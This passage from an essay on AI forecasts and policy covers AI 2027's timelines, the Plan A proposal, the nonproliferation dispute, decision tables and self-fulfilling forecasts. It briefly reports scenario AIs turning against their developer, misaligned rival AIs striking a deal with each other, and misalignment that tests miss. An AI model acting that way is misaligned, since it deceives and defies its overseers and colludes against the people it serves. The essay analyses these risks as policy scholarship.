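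The authors offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Kokotajlo particularly wanted optimists at AI companies to describe in detail how everything would turn out fine. The contest drew only about 15 entries, and he thought most of them were poor.

Much of this evidence comes from the authors themselves, who would naturally describe their motives kindly. Sun gave a reason to believe them that doesn't rely on their word. They put dates on their predictions so that people could later show them to be wrong, which takes some courage if the aim is only to persuade. This is a fair point, but a near date is also more alarming than a distant one, so an alarmist might have chosen the same year.

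Separating the reason for inventing the events from the reason for publishing them makes the charge much weaker. Hurricane forecasters hope that people will leave town, and nobody thinks they alter the storm's predicted track to make that happen. Kokotajlo's remarks about the bus explain why he wanted people to read the story much better than they explain why Agent-4 wins in it. He also worried that AI companies would use the story to justify going faster, which would defeat the purpose of a campaign to slow them down.

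A sincere team can still be wrong. In *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter defends the authors by pointing to the footnote and to Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI over safety. The critic replies that his departure shows he disagreed with the company on at least one serious matter, but not that he gave up most of its assumptions. This is a better objection than the charge of advocacy. If people at AI companies overestimate how fast their work will change the world, someone who learned to forecast among them may do the same, even with the best intentions.

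### Choices that accuracy does not settle

Even forecasters who care only about accuracy must choose what to write about. Kokotajlo describes the future as a branching tree. No single branch is likely, so the authors needed a reason other than likelihood to describe one branch rather than another.

In AI 2027, for instance, the team chose to make one company dominant, with its American rivals three to nine months behind. By early 2026 several companies seemed to be close to the lead, so the team published another scenario, in which OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind. A committee that controls a company far ahead of its domestic rivals can slow AI development across the country, but if two rivals are a month behind, it can slow only its own company. So a reader of the second scenario will probably think more about laws that bind all of the companies.

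AI 2027 splits its story in October 2027, but it could have done so earlier. In February the President decides against nationalising OpenBrain and settles for tighter security requirements, too late to stop Chinese spies from stealing Agent-2. In August Chinese diplomats propose an arms control treaty, without success. Splitting the story then would have given readers a choice between a treaty and an arms race, whereas the October split is about whether to go on trusting a particular AI. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team was working on two more branches that would split off earlier.

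The vote is also one of the events that AI 2027 was least equipped to predict. Detailed published research supports its forecasts of computing power, timing and the AI's goals, but Sun pointed out that it had no comparable forecast for politics. Kokotajlo answered that the team had asked people at Washington think tanks and in congressional offices, that nobody knew, and that they had picked a best guess. In the story, Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election, though Kokotajlo was not confident that Vance would even run. An early draft had California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, becoming law, which the team changed when the bill failed. The story's turning point falls in the least researched part of the forecast, probably because a decision about whether to slow down is bound to be political.

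Kokotajlo's team decided what happens in AI 2027, and then Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more entertaining. The story includes a protest of 10,000 people in Washington and an approval rating of minus 35% for OpenBrain. Such details didn't make the forecast more accurate, and Kokotajlo says that people sometimes think the authors are more confident than they are. The authors defend being so concrete by saying that working through events one by one makes them notice questions they would otherwise miss, and that definite claims let others check later who was right.

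Vivid writing also attracts readers, which may be the main reason so many people heard of this forecast. To counter the false air of certainty, Kokotajlo proposes that more people write scenarios, so that readers can compare several possible futures. The contest drew only 15 entries, so most readers have seen only his scenario.

### The year in the title

According to Alexander, when work on AI 2027 began in the summer of 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, was 2027. The median moved to 2028 before publication, but the team kept 2027 in the title because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and, Alexander admitted, "because it would be annoying to change". Other team members, including Alexander, had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that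 the team saw roughly a 20% chance of events moving at least that quickly.

The most likely year in a forecast can still have a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives the explosion a 2% chance of coming in 2025, 5% in 2026, 14% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the remaining 49% spread thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is a 79% chance that the explosion will come later. Her median is 2030, the year the running total passes 50%. She could honestly call her scenario either "AI 2027" or "AI 2030".

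The president who took office in January 2025 will still be in office at the end of 2027, but not in 2030. Setting the scenario in 2027 therefore places the crisis under the officials who were in power when it came out, rather than their successors. Nothing suggests that the authors chose 2027 for this reason, but the date probably made the scenario feel more urgent in Washington. Their probability estimates would also have allowed a later date.

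In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything over the course of 2027. The authors describe this speed as roughly their median forecast and the start date as closer to their mode. They think the change could plausibly happen five times slower or faster, taking five years or about ten weeks.

They have revised their dates several times since. In July 2025 they noted on the website that changes to their model had pushed one median back by a year and a half. In November 2025 they added there, to prevent misunderstandings, that they did not know when AGI would arrive. By then Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030. Two of his co-authors had moved from 2031 at publication to 2035 and 2033.

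In the spring of 2026, however, the dates moved earlier. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that over about three months his median for a milestone called Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Automated Coder, a much lower bar than strong AGI, is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

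| Milestone | What it means | Medians |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | AI does any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply | Lifland: 2030 (April 2025) |
| Automated Coder | The company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work | Kokotajlo: late 2029, then mid-2028 (April 2026). Lifland: early 2032, then mid-2030 (April 2026) |
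| Strong AGI | AI does virtually everything top humans can do, as well or better, faster and more cheaply | Kokotajlo: 2028 (April 2025), then 2030 (November 2025). Two co-authors: both 2031, then 2035 and 2033 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Kokotajlo and Lifland: about 1.5 years earlier in April 2026 than in their previous forecast |

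In the AI 2027 story, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence by December. Kokotajlo's forecasts of 2030 for strong AGI and mid-2028 for Automated Coder refer to different events, so the gap between them doesn't mean that he moved his forecast by about two years. It also isn't safe to subtract the later shift of a year and a half from the November figures for strong AGI, because that shift applies to an AI that matches top experts at cognitive tasks but need not be faster or cheaper than they are.

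One of Kokotajlo's several reasons for the change was a judgement about how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. The team relies partly on estimates by METR, a research organisation, of how long a software task an AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo had assumed that an AI would qualify once it could complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability. He lowered this to one year because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings. Kokotajlo now thinks that task length doubles every four months, so on a steady trend this adjustment brings the date forward by about six months.

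The authors thought it more likely that 2027 would end without an intelligence explosion, although that outcome would make the title look wrong. When the team graded its scenario, it found that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the story. It calculated that companies would reach Automated Coder in 2028 at that pace.

### What the authors have recommended since

*AI 2027* promised recommendations in later work and linked to an opinion piece as a preview. In 2025 Kokotajlo told Sun that the team was preparing a "policy playbook" about what should happen, as opposed to what they thought would happen. He planned to illustrate it with another branch of the existing scenario and expected the website eventually to offer four endings, which would have put forecasts and recommendations side by side in the same format.

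The AI Futures Project gave advice on its blog long before it published its main proposal, the playbook. The blog's 2025 sitemap lists "Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical", which came out soon after the scenario, and later "What you can do about AI 2027". In December 2025 the project published a post by Nick Marsh on early American policy priorities, which makes two recommendations according to its subtitle. People who read only the scenario, which had by far the larger audience, would not have learned what the team wanted.

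In the post *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025), the team called *AI 2027* "a descriptive forecast" and its next big project, also a scenario, "prescriptive". The team argued that many proposals for handling AGI fall apart when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. Writing the story exposes weak points that an abstract argument can hide. This test is useful, but passing it shows only that a proposal has at least one believable route to success, which may still be as unlikely as the slowdown ending.

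The result was *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo again called a recommendation when he spoke to Lawfare. Alexander contributed some writing but is not among its listed authors. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he calls it a wish list and says his account is only his own opinion. Both labels describe advice, and its authors say more plainly that they are giving advice than they did about the first scenario.

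The story begins in a world much like that of *AI 2027*. The authors then have the American government make only good choices, while China and everyone else behave as the authors would expect, which includes trying to cheat. America's actions in the story are therefore recommendations, and China's responses are a conditional forecast of what would happen if America followed them.

The main recommendation is a deal in which the two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that each side can inspect. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. In the early 2030s both countries would raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause with AI at about the level of the greatest human minds, keep it under close guard, and use it to work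 out how to make more powerful AI safe.

Plan A differs from the slowdown ending, as the team had promised. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months after its AI has already begun to work against it, and a small group ends up in charge. In Plan A, the countries make their deal before the intelligence explosion, and people everywhere have access to the resulting AI. Axios reported that the proposal also involves more transparency from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the team were "not exactly de-growthers". According to Alexander, the economy in the story grows at double- and even triple-digit annual rates.

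The advice still depends on forecasts, including what would go wrong if the delay lasted too long. Alexander thinks the deal might collapse, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did after barely two years. China might have hidden the missing 1.5% of chips, and the team calculates that China would need more than a decade to produce a dangerous AI with them. If the true figure were fifty years, people with the same values would have less reason to hurry. Alexander also acknowledges the largest assumption, writing that if AI is only going to bring some impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of this matters much.

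The year in the new title is also easy to misread. Axios described the proposal as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040. Alexander says that in the story, superintelligence arrives soon after people hand some powers of government to trustworthy AI in 2040, but that this timing is only for narrative flow. He would wait until 2100 if the AIs reported that they needed that long to be sure superintelligence was safe.

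## How a forecast leads to a recommendation

Kokotajlo's team wants the American and Chinese governments to control the supply of advanced AI chips. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands. Their forecasts don't fully explain this difference, because a recommendation also depends on what people stand to gain or lose. The skipper in the harbour town could use the forecast to decide what to do only because she also knew what the crane and the boat were worth. Her choice was fairly easy, since her boat would be safe ashore. A government choosing an AI policy has no safe option, because every policy does some harm in every future.

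### A worked example

Suppose a government must choose between wide access, where almost anyone can obtain powerful AI models, and central control, where a few licensed organisations hold them. AI may turn out to be uncontrollable, or it may turn out to be an ordinary technology. The losses below are invented and measure all kinds of harm on one scale.

| Policy | Loss if AI proves uncontrollable | Loss if AI proves ordinary | Average loss if the chance of uncontrollable AI is 30% |
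|---|---|---|---|
| Wide access | 100 | 5 | 33.5 |
| Central control | 60 | 15 | 28.5 |
| Central control, as judged by someone who thinks it does more harm in an ordinary world | 60 | 45 | 49.5 |

If p is the probability that AI proves uncontrollable, the expected loss is 100p + 5(1 − p) under wide access and 60p + 15(1 − p) under central control. Central control reduces the loss by 40 if AI is uncontrollable and increases it by 10 if AI is ordinary, so it is the better policy when p is above 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. For the person in the bottom row, it increases the loss by 40 if AI is ordinary, so the threshold is 40/(40 + 40), or 50%. Two officials who agree that p is 30% will therefore recommend opposite policies if one uses the first set of losses and the other uses the bottom row, and both will be reasoning correctly.

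Two people who disagree about central control of AI may disagree about what it would do. One might expect it to leave two companies charging monopoly prices, while the other might expect regulators to prevent that. Or they might agree on its effects and differ over how bad it is for the state to decide who may build a model. Evidence from other regulated industries could help with the first disagreement but not much with the second.

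The loss of 60 is also a conditional forecast, because it assumes that central control partly works. If thieves and cheap copies would soon undo central control, so that the loss was 95, the threshold would rise to 10/15, or about 67%. If central control made uncontrollable AI more dangerous, the loss would exceed 100, and no probability of uncontrollable AI would justify central control. Averaging the losses is a choice too. Someone who cares only about avoiding the worst outcome would pick central control even if the chance of uncontrollable AI were 1%.

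### Whether one defence weakens the other

In Part IV of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers face a dilemma like the one in the table. They write that defending against a superintelligence would mean uniting humanity against a common enemy and putting AI under central control. They are more worried about people who use AI for terrorism or cyberwar or, most often, to make money in ways that increase inequality. Defending against those people means preventing the concentration of power, often by making powerful AI more widely available.

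Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, argues that the dilemma is mostly false. He says that few people, if any, want to ban open models while leaving companies alone. His team expects the companies' own models to become dangerous long before open ones do, so it would regulate the companies first. A rule that binds the largest companies, or a treaty that slows down both America and China, could reduce both the risk of uncontrollable AI and the power of those companies. Either would be a third policy in the table, with a fairly low loss in both columns.

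This is a good answer for the near future but less convincing later on, because Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open models are at most a few months behind the best private ones. If companies stopped at a legal limit, developers of open models would soon catch up, and the government would have to extend the limit to open models or let it lapse. If two governments inspected every advanced chip, as Kokotajlo's team now recommends, they would hold a great deal of power themselves.

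Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation doesn't depend on the dilemma, because they think the policy would fail to achieve its own aims. Many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, and the cost of training falls every year. Criminals can ignore a licensing law. If everyone relied on a few models, one flaw could expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A single leak of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would defeat the policy. Someone who accepts all this would put the chance that nonproliferation fails at 95% or more, where an advocate of central control would put it at 60%, but could still expect superintelligence within three years.

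The two restated the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026. They write that nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was enforceable, they argue, only because enriched uranium is hard to get, and AI has no equivalent bottleneck.

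Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains more precisely when this argument works. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any particular level of ability drops quickly. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that wants to stop novices from engineering smallpox has to restrict a fixed ability, so it will have to watch more and more people as that ability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

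Limiting who can train the most advanced models is easier for a government, because training them currently takes hundreds of thousands of chips. Toner says her argument doesn't apply to such policies. Restrictions on chips are therefore better suited to the danger in *AI 2027* than to terrorism, at least while only giant clusters can produce that danger. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay misses this distinction because it discusses export controls, licences and bans on open models together. Restrictions on releasing models wouldn't address the danger in *AI 2027*. A 2026 article in Lawfare points out that rules about deployment don't cover what companies do with AI internally, and Agent-4 turns against OpenBrain while the company is using it internally.

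Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead. Their best evidence comes from computer security, where automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download those tools, and defenders used them to fix their own systems first. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier computer viruses were painful and that teenagers could bring down major websites. They argue that making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA whether or not the attacker learned from a chatbot.

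Alexander objects that spreading a technology doesn't obviously help a government respond to emergencies. He asks whether, after a terrorist attack, officials would find it easier to tighten sanctions in a world of a few large banks or one of thousands of cryptocurrencies. His example is fair, because central control helps when officials need to act quickly on everyone at once. The Windows example is also fair, but it concerns a different kind of emergency, the failure of something everyone depends on, in which variety helps.

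His other, more serious objection is that using AI to defend against AI assumes the defender's AI is loyal. If both sides' systems are misaligned, they may make a deal with each other, as the American and Chinese AIs do in the race ending of *AI 2027*. The history of computer security offers little evidence about this case, since the automated tools that find software flaws have no aims of their own.

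### Compromise and buying time

Politicians who are unsure which future to expect will look for a compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise is unlikely to work where the two defences conflict, though they see no need for one on measures such as transparency, which help in either future.

Whether a compromise is the best choice depends on how much it achieves. A compromise exactly midway between wide access and central control would have a loss of 80 if AI proved uncontrollable and 10 if it didn't. At a 20% chance of uncontrollable AI, all three policies would have an expected loss of 24, and at any other chance one of the two extremes would do better than the compromise. A compromise that burdened honest developers while thieves still got the models would do even worse. But a compromise with losses of 75 and 8 would be the best of the three whenever the chance was between about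 11% and 32%.

Toner proposes delaying the spread of dangerous abilities for a limited time and using the delay, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare. This might work better than the midpoint. Governments could help power companies improve their security, encourage developers to build the best models into defensive software, and stockpile protective equipment. The public loses little from a short delay, and the preparations stay useful after it ends. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly recommend adaptation as a complement to policies that limit the spread of AI.

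Kapoor and Narayanan had come close to this position by 2026. They wrote that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. They still think nonproliferation can gain a few months at most. They also doubt that governments would let temporary restrictions expire, and ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. Their historical examples are mixed. American officials tried to restrict encryption software, until court rulings and executive action rolled the restrictions back. They also describe how terrorist attacks with dynamite led to a lasting expansion of government surveillance.

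Toner limits her proposal to misuse. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none of living with machines more capable than they are. If AI itself is the danger, a delay helps only if researchers use the time to learn how to control it.

### Deciding without probabilities

The worked example needs a probability that AI will prove uncontrollable. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has an estimate good enough to justify public policy. They gave their reasons in an earlier newsletter essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

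Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", know of only three ways to defend a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can count past accidents involving similar drivers. Someone with a reliable model of the situation can calculate the probability, as Sherlock Holmes can once he works out that a thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel and wants to know the chance that it is in the next one. Otherwise the number is the forecaster's own judgement. Human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent and no reliable model, so forecasters have only their judgement, and they disagree widely. In a tournament run in 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. If a government would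 take drastic action only when the risk exceeded 1%, its policy would depend on which group it asked.

A good forecasting record doesn't settle whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster could exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Under a common method of scoring forecasts, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with confidence.

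*AI as Normal Technology* makes a partly political argument: the state shouldn't restrict freedom because of contested beliefs, so officials who ban something should be able to explain the estimate behind the ban to the people it disadvantages.

The best reply is that uncertainty about the risks doesn't support either side. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, argued that if the risks are so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would make things worse. He agreed that policies should do some good even if the danger is negligible, but thought the same should hold if it is great. Alexander adds that Narayanan and Kapoor apply their standard unevenly, because they treat the erosion of social trust as a risk worth acting on although nobody has a precise model of how AI will cause it. They could answer that funding journalism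 restricts nobody's freedom, but that concerns the policy's drawbacks rather than the quality of the forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Neither policy in the table meets this standard. The loss from wide access is 40 higher than the loss from central control if AI is uncontrollable, and the loss from central control is 10 higher if AI is ordinary. One standard rule for choosing without probabilities is to minimize the largest possible regret, which here means choosing central control. With the higher loss of 45, the largest regret is 40 for both policies, so they tie under this rule. Giving up probabilities therefore doesn't lead to wide access. Narayanan and Kapoor favor wide access because they give extra weight to freedom and expect restrictions to fail.

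Narayanan and Kapoor do allow forecasts to influence policy in other ways. On the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the figure but did not consider it important, because the question defined intelligence by exam results. They wrote that if they believed the same forecast about AGI in a fuller sense, they would want the safe transition to AGI to be a global priority. So their priorities depend partly on a forecast, even though they won't give it a probability.

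### One forecast, opposite advice

People who expect very fast progress disagree sharply about what to do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups, two of which largely agree about speed. One group thinks the first country to build superintelligence will be able to dominate all the others. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", thought a lead of only months might be decisive. He wanted America and its allies to win the race and then offer China a deal that included nonproliferation. The other group expects that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence, so they think winning the race would be no better than losing it.

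These two groups make the same forecast about speed but different forecasts about control. Even people who agree about both can disagree about racing. Suppose two officials believe that a race has a 30% chance of ending in lost control, which they both rate as a loss of 100. They believe a slowdown would cut this chance to 10% but add a 50% chance of Chinese dominance. Racing then has an expected loss of 30. If the first official rates Chinese dominance as a loss of 50, slowing down has an expected loss of 10 + 25 = 35, so she would race. If the second rates it at 20, slowing down has an expected loss of 10 + 10 = 20, so he would slow down. If the first official came to think that inspectors could enforce a treaty, she might change her mind without changing her values or her forecast of AI progress.

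A forecast can also affect which options people consider. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared a text by MIRI, which wants international limits on AI or a halt, with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible. Both MIRI and Andreessen expect AI to transform the world. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that stories like these present the course of technology as settled and so narrow the range of policies that seem possible. They studied only one text from each movement, so their work illustrates the argument but doesn't show that governments have responded this way. The worry is still plausible, because an official who is certain that superintelligence will arrive by 2027 will not spend much time comparing ways to delay it.

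People who expect slow change also disagree about policy. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, shares Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast about jobs but not their advice. Kapoor and Narayanan say he thinks AI's unpredictable abilities set it apart from earlier technologies.

### Opposed forecasts, the same advice

The two camps' joint statement, published in Asterisk in November 2025, shows that people who expect very different futures can still give much of the same advice. It grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where some of its authors spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together, wrote the first draft.

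The first five of its eleven points are mostly forecasts. The first is that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and the second is that it won't be if strong AGI arrives soon. The second follows almost directly from the definition of strong AGI, so both sides could easily accept it. The other three are that AI will soon match experts on most existing tests, that it may still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029, and that it will matter at least as much as the internet.

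The authors then say they are moving from predictions to policy, but the sixth point contains both. In it, they describe aligning AI with human values as an unsolved problem, forecast that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and recommend treating every system as possibly misaligned. The other points are that AI must not control critical systems, that developers should be open about safety and accept independent audits, that governments need more expertise, that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

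The two sides often support the same measure for different reasons. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect AI that automates its own research to improve explosively, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data, among other things, to slow that improvement. Both want to know if a company is trying to automate AI research. In the table, a measure that revealed this would lower the loss in both columns, so people could adopt it without agreeing on how probable each forecast is.

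The two sides also make similar forecasts for the next few years, so the statement is weaker evidence than it first appears that advice doesn't depend on forecasts. Both think that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 and that early 2029 will look much like today, although Kokotajlo's side agrees "only barely". Some of the shared advice applies only to this period. The ban on letting AI control critical systems concerns current AI, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen say in a note that it may make sense to hand important decisions to an AI once people have rigorously shown that it is safe.

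The statement doesn't say whether governments should restrict open models, require licences for powerful AI, control chip exports, pause development or negotiate a treaty. The two columns of the table show opposing positions on these questions. The statement also asks governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion but doesn't say what to do if they find one. Kokotajlo's team would probably want them to stop it, while Narayanan and Kapoor might be satisfied with making it public.

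Even the agreed measures have made little progress. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see the American federal government take concrete action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers.

### When the policy influences the forecast

What people want to do can also affect what they are willing to believe, and sometimes it should. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain. Scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis, and this should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

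The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that values can help determine how much evidence is enough, but that treating them as evidence is wishful thinking. A toxicologist who dreads poisoning people may call a chemical dangerous after fewer tests than a colleague would want, but she can't conclude that it is dangerous just because she wants it banned.

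The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Kokotajlo's team comes fairly close to this by publishing its medians, which an official can compare with her own threshold. But forecasters still have to make judgements, such as how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities for their central claims, so readers can't easily separate what the two expect from how much evidence they would need to change course.

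Both camps adjust their standards of evidence to how harmful a mistake would be. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan set a higher bar for policies that act before any harm has occurred, place burdens on companies for what other people do with their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. Alexander wants to prepare for a world in which people get only one chance to handle the greatest danger. These are legitimate reasons for the camps to use different thresholds, like the 20% and 50% in the table.

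Narayanan and Kapoor go further in a note to their newsletter essay. They list several reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk of extinction, and say they find the reasons for underestimating it less persuasive. They leave out the reasons for underestimating it as beyond the essay's scope, on the grounds that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. A burden of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before officials act. It is not a good reason to examine errors on only one side, which can make the evidence look weaker than it is.

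A more serious charge is motivated forecasting, which means believing a forecast because it supports a policy one likes. Both camps have faced this charge. The critic who wrote *AI is Not Normal Technology* suspects admirers of *AI as Normal Technology* of it. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who think doom is likely are more inclined to take up forecasting, and that a high estimate of doom has become a sign of membership in the AI safety community. These suspicions are plausible, but neither side shows that a particular forecaster changed a number to suit a policy.

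The match between forecasts and policies in each camp doesn't show that people chose their forecasts to suit their policies, because a sincere person who expects AI to escape control will usually want more control over AI. The history of the dispute doesn't show this either. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who doubted the catastrophic risks came together as a camp in 2024, largely during the fight over California's AI safety bill. Some of them may have grown more sceptical because they disliked the bill. But in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the scholars in the camp opposed the bill because they found the arguments for it unconvincing, in which case their beliefs came before their opposition.

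Researchers could test the charge that policy preferences shape forecasts by asking some people for forecasts before telling them which policy the answers would support, and others afterwards. They could also check whether a forecaster's mistakes tend to favour the same policy. Kokotajlo's team has moved its dates in both directions, later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, which is mild evidence against the charge. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts would be harder to check, because the main ones cover decades. They also say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the core of their thesis is an account of how AI affects society, not any specific impact it might have.

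## How publishing a forecast can change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can change what happens. In the harbour town, a forecast of 200 deaths would turn out wrong because people believed it and left. A forecast can also come true because people believe it. Sociologists and economists studied both effects long before the dispute about AI, and some asked whether a forecaster can allow for people's reactions and still be right.

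### The bank run

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton told an invented story about the Last National Bank. In 1932 the bank is sound and can quickly turn many of its assets into cash. One Wednesday some depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent, and they queue to take out their savings. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it. No bank can repay everyone at once, so by the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent.

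Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict. People respond to what they believe about a situation as well as to the situation itself, and their response becomes part of it. In his example, two nations both think war between them is inevitable. Each builds up its army as a defence, the other takes this for preparation to attack, and the growing stockpiles help bring on the war.

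By Merton's definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy is false when people first believe it. The mistake is very hard to notice afterwards, because whoever started a rumour that a bank was insolvent can point to its locked doors as proof. Merton's main concern was racial prejudice, which he thought sustained itself this way. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes. After the First World War, thousands of unemployed Black workers then took jobs at firms where unions were on strike, since few other employers would hire them. Merton inferred that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, because Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had admitted Black workers.

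In a looser sense, a self-fulfilling prophecy is any forecast that becomes more likely to come true because people act on it, even if it had some truth from the start. Merton mentions the opposite effect, the self-defeating forecast, only in a footnote, where he calls it the "suicidal prophecy". A traffic app can cause this effect when it shows a road as clear, because drivers then switch to it and fill it up.

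### Whether a public forecast can be accurate

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928 he argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would affect economic activity and so change the outcome, and concluded that economists could not forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, were more hopeful. They distinguished private forecasts, which affect nothing because the forecaster keeps them to herself, from public ones, and asked when a public forecast could still come true after people reacted to it. That year, Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts.

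Their answer requires a reaction function, a rule that gives the actual probability of an event for each probability a forecaster might publish. If f is the published probability of a disaster and R(f) is the actual probability after people react, the forecast is consistent when f = R(f).

Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance, f, that a town's hospital will run out of beds this winter. A higher forecast leads more people to avoid crowds, so the actual risk is, say, 0.6 − 0.5f. If she publishes 0.6, the risk without any warning, people stay at home and the risk falls to 0.3, half of what she forecast. To be accurate, she has to publish 0.4, the solution to f = 0.6 − 0.5f.

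Now suppose she publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If her figure is below 0.5, depositors leave their money where it is, and the chance of failure is 0.2. If it is 0.5 or more, they rush to withdraw, and the chance of failure is 0.8. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 would therefore both be accurate, but the second would start a run.

Finally, suppose she publishes the chance of a flood, and the town council will repair the flood wall only if her figure is 0.5 or more. The risk is 0.8 without repairs and 0.2 with them. If she publishes 0.8, the repairs lower the risk to 0.2, and if she publishes 0.2, the risk stays at 0.8. No figure she publishes can match the resulting risk. The closest she can get is 0.5, which is off by 0.3.

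| Forecast | Actual risk once people have reacted | Consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital runs out of beds | 0.6 − 0.5f | 0.4 |
| The bank fails | 0.2 if f is below 0.5, otherwise 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| The town floods | 0.8 if f is below 0.5, otherwise 0.2 | None |

### Simon's condition

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that at least one consistent forecast exists if the reaction function is continuous, which means that a small enough change in the published figure never makes the actual risk jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain Simon's argument by drawing the reaction function as a curve in a square, with the published forecast along the bottom and the actual risk up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The forecast equals the risk along the diagonal. The curve must start on or above the diagonal, because the risk can't be less than 0, and end on or below it, because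 the risk can't be more than 1. A continuous curve must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is consistent.

The flood curve starts at 0.8, above the diagonal. When the forecast reaches 0.5, the council steps in and the curve drops straight to 0.2, below the diagonal, without touching it. The bank curve also has a jump, but it meets the diagonal at 0.2 and 0.8. A consistent forecast always exists if the curve is continuous, and can exist even if it isn't.

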